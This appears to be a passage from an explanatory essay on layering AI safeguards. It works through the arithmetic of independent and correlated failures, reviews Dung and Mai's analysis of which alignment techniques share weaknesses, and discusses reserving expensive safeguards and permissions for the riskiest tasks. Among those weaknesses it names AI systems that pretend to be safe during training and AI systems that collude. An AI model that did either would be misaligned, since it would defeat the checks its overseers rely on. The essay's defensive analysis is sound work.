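The 48-hour repair time is well below the 2.5 weeks in the example. But in this study, people had already identified the failures and built benchmarks to measure them. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents have nothing to improve if a failure is so new or rare that no benchmark exists. People would first have to notice an unanticipated failure and find a way to measure it, which could take much longer than the repair.

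### When do two safeguards fail together?

Designers can put several safeguards in a row instead of relying on one and repairing it. A failure then does harm only if it gets past all of them. If two safeguards each miss 10% of failures, and their misses are independent, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%.

Now suppose a fifth of each safeguard's misses come from a common cause that defeats both, as the tsunami at Fukushima defeated the main and backup equipment. That cause accounts for 2% of all failures. Each safeguard misses another 8% independently, so both miss

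0.02 + 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0264,

or about 2.6%. Three-quarters of these joint misses come from the common cause. If the common cause also defeats a third safeguard of the same kind, adding it lowers the total only to 2.05%, because the 2% remains.

If S and R fail independently, adding S to R helps much more against anticipated failures than unanticipated ones. S misses 2% of anticipated failures and R misses 15%, so together they miss 0.3%. S misses 80% of unanticipated failures and R misses 15%, so together they miss 12%, which is only slightly better than R alone. If every unanticipated failure that gets past R also gets past S, adding S provides no extra protection against unanticipated failures.

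When 5% of failures are unanticipated, R and S together let through about 9 failures per 1,000, compared with 59 for S alone and 150 for R alone. A designer who can use both may therefore not have to choose. But a designer who already has R and can add only one more safeguard must still choose between S and a second robust safeguard. Adding the robust one would leave 2.25% of all failures if it fails independently of R, while adding S would leave 0.3% of anticipated failures and 12% of unanticipated ones. The two options are equally good when one failure in six is unanticipated, the same break-even share as for S and R alone.

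In practice, two robust safeguards may share some weaknesses. If they share a fifth of their misses, together they miss 4.4% of failures. Adding S is then the better choice unless more than about 35% of failures are unanticipated. A specialised safeguard can be a useful second layer because it works differently from the robust one.

Layering safeguards can also increase false alarms. If either of two filters can refuse a request, and each independently refuses 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse about 2%. Requiring both filters to agree would cut this to 0.01%, but if each independently misses 10% of harmful requests, the pair would then miss 19%.

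### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Several AI developers layer safeguards because no single technique is reliable enough. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of layering depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

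Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and asked whether each might fail under seven conditions:

- developers are unwilling to accept the cost of safety
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps
- models start pretending to be safe early in training
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on narrow bad examples causes wider misconduct
- checking a task is not much easier than doing it
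- safety training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI rates the answers according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
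| Representation engineering | Developers alter how a model represents ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | People divide tasks among weaker AIs, then train those AIs on the combined results | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and easy to combine, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three may add less protection than it seems to. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of these weaknesses, but they cost much more, and developers may be unwilling to pay for them.

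Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a model that only pretends to be safe, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. Both could still fail if a model carries its safety training over to new situations in dangerous ways. Six of the seven techniques, all but Scientist AI, share this weakness, so the same unfamiliar situation could cause all six to fail.

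Dung and Mai base their analysis on judgement instead of experiments, and they call it exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, iterated amplification is marked as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but they warn in the text that it may be prone to both. They don't estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique would fail under it, so nobody can use the table to calculate the chance that several techniques fail together. They also leave out monitoring and other safeguards that work after training, which may have different weaknesses.

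Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often favour techniques with different weaknesses, even if those techniques are less reliable on their own. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 10% of failures. If a second also misses 10%, half of them because of a weakness it shares with the first and the rest independently, together they miss about 5.3%. If the second instead misses 20%, all independently of the first, together they miss 2%. Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some techniques in reserve so that developers can switch to them if conditions change.

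### Saving the most expensive safeguards for the riskiest tasks

A developer may be unable to afford several safeguards on every task. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* proposes keeping very reliable but expensive AI systems for the small share of tasks where most of the catastrophic risk lies. If such a system costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one and handles 0.1% of equally sized tasks, total cost rises by

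0.001 × (100 − 1) = 0.099,

or about 10%. Anthropic's two-stage classifier already uses a similar idea, since a cheap probe decides which conversations need a closer look.

How much this helps depends on which tasks the expensive system handles. Suppose it prevents nine-tenths of the harm in those tasks. If they contain 90% of the total risk, the total falls by 81%. If they contain only 30%, it falls by 27% for the same cost.

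Some risky tasks are easy to identify, such as the proposal's examples of developing advanced AI models and moving a large company's database. Others may look routine until something goes wrong, and unanticipated failures are likely to involve these. An opponent who knows which tasks receive extra protection can also attack through the less protected ones. The proposal accepts that concentrating protection would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect this.

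Another option is to design the work so that only a few tasks can do serious harm. Companies do this when they let only a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else submit a request. Similarly, a developer could give only the most reliable AI system permission to make payments or delete records. Other systems couldn't make a payment directly, whatever caused them to fail, although they could still send the reliable system a misleading request. The developer has to know which permissions are dangerous, but doesn't have to predict which tasks will go wrong.
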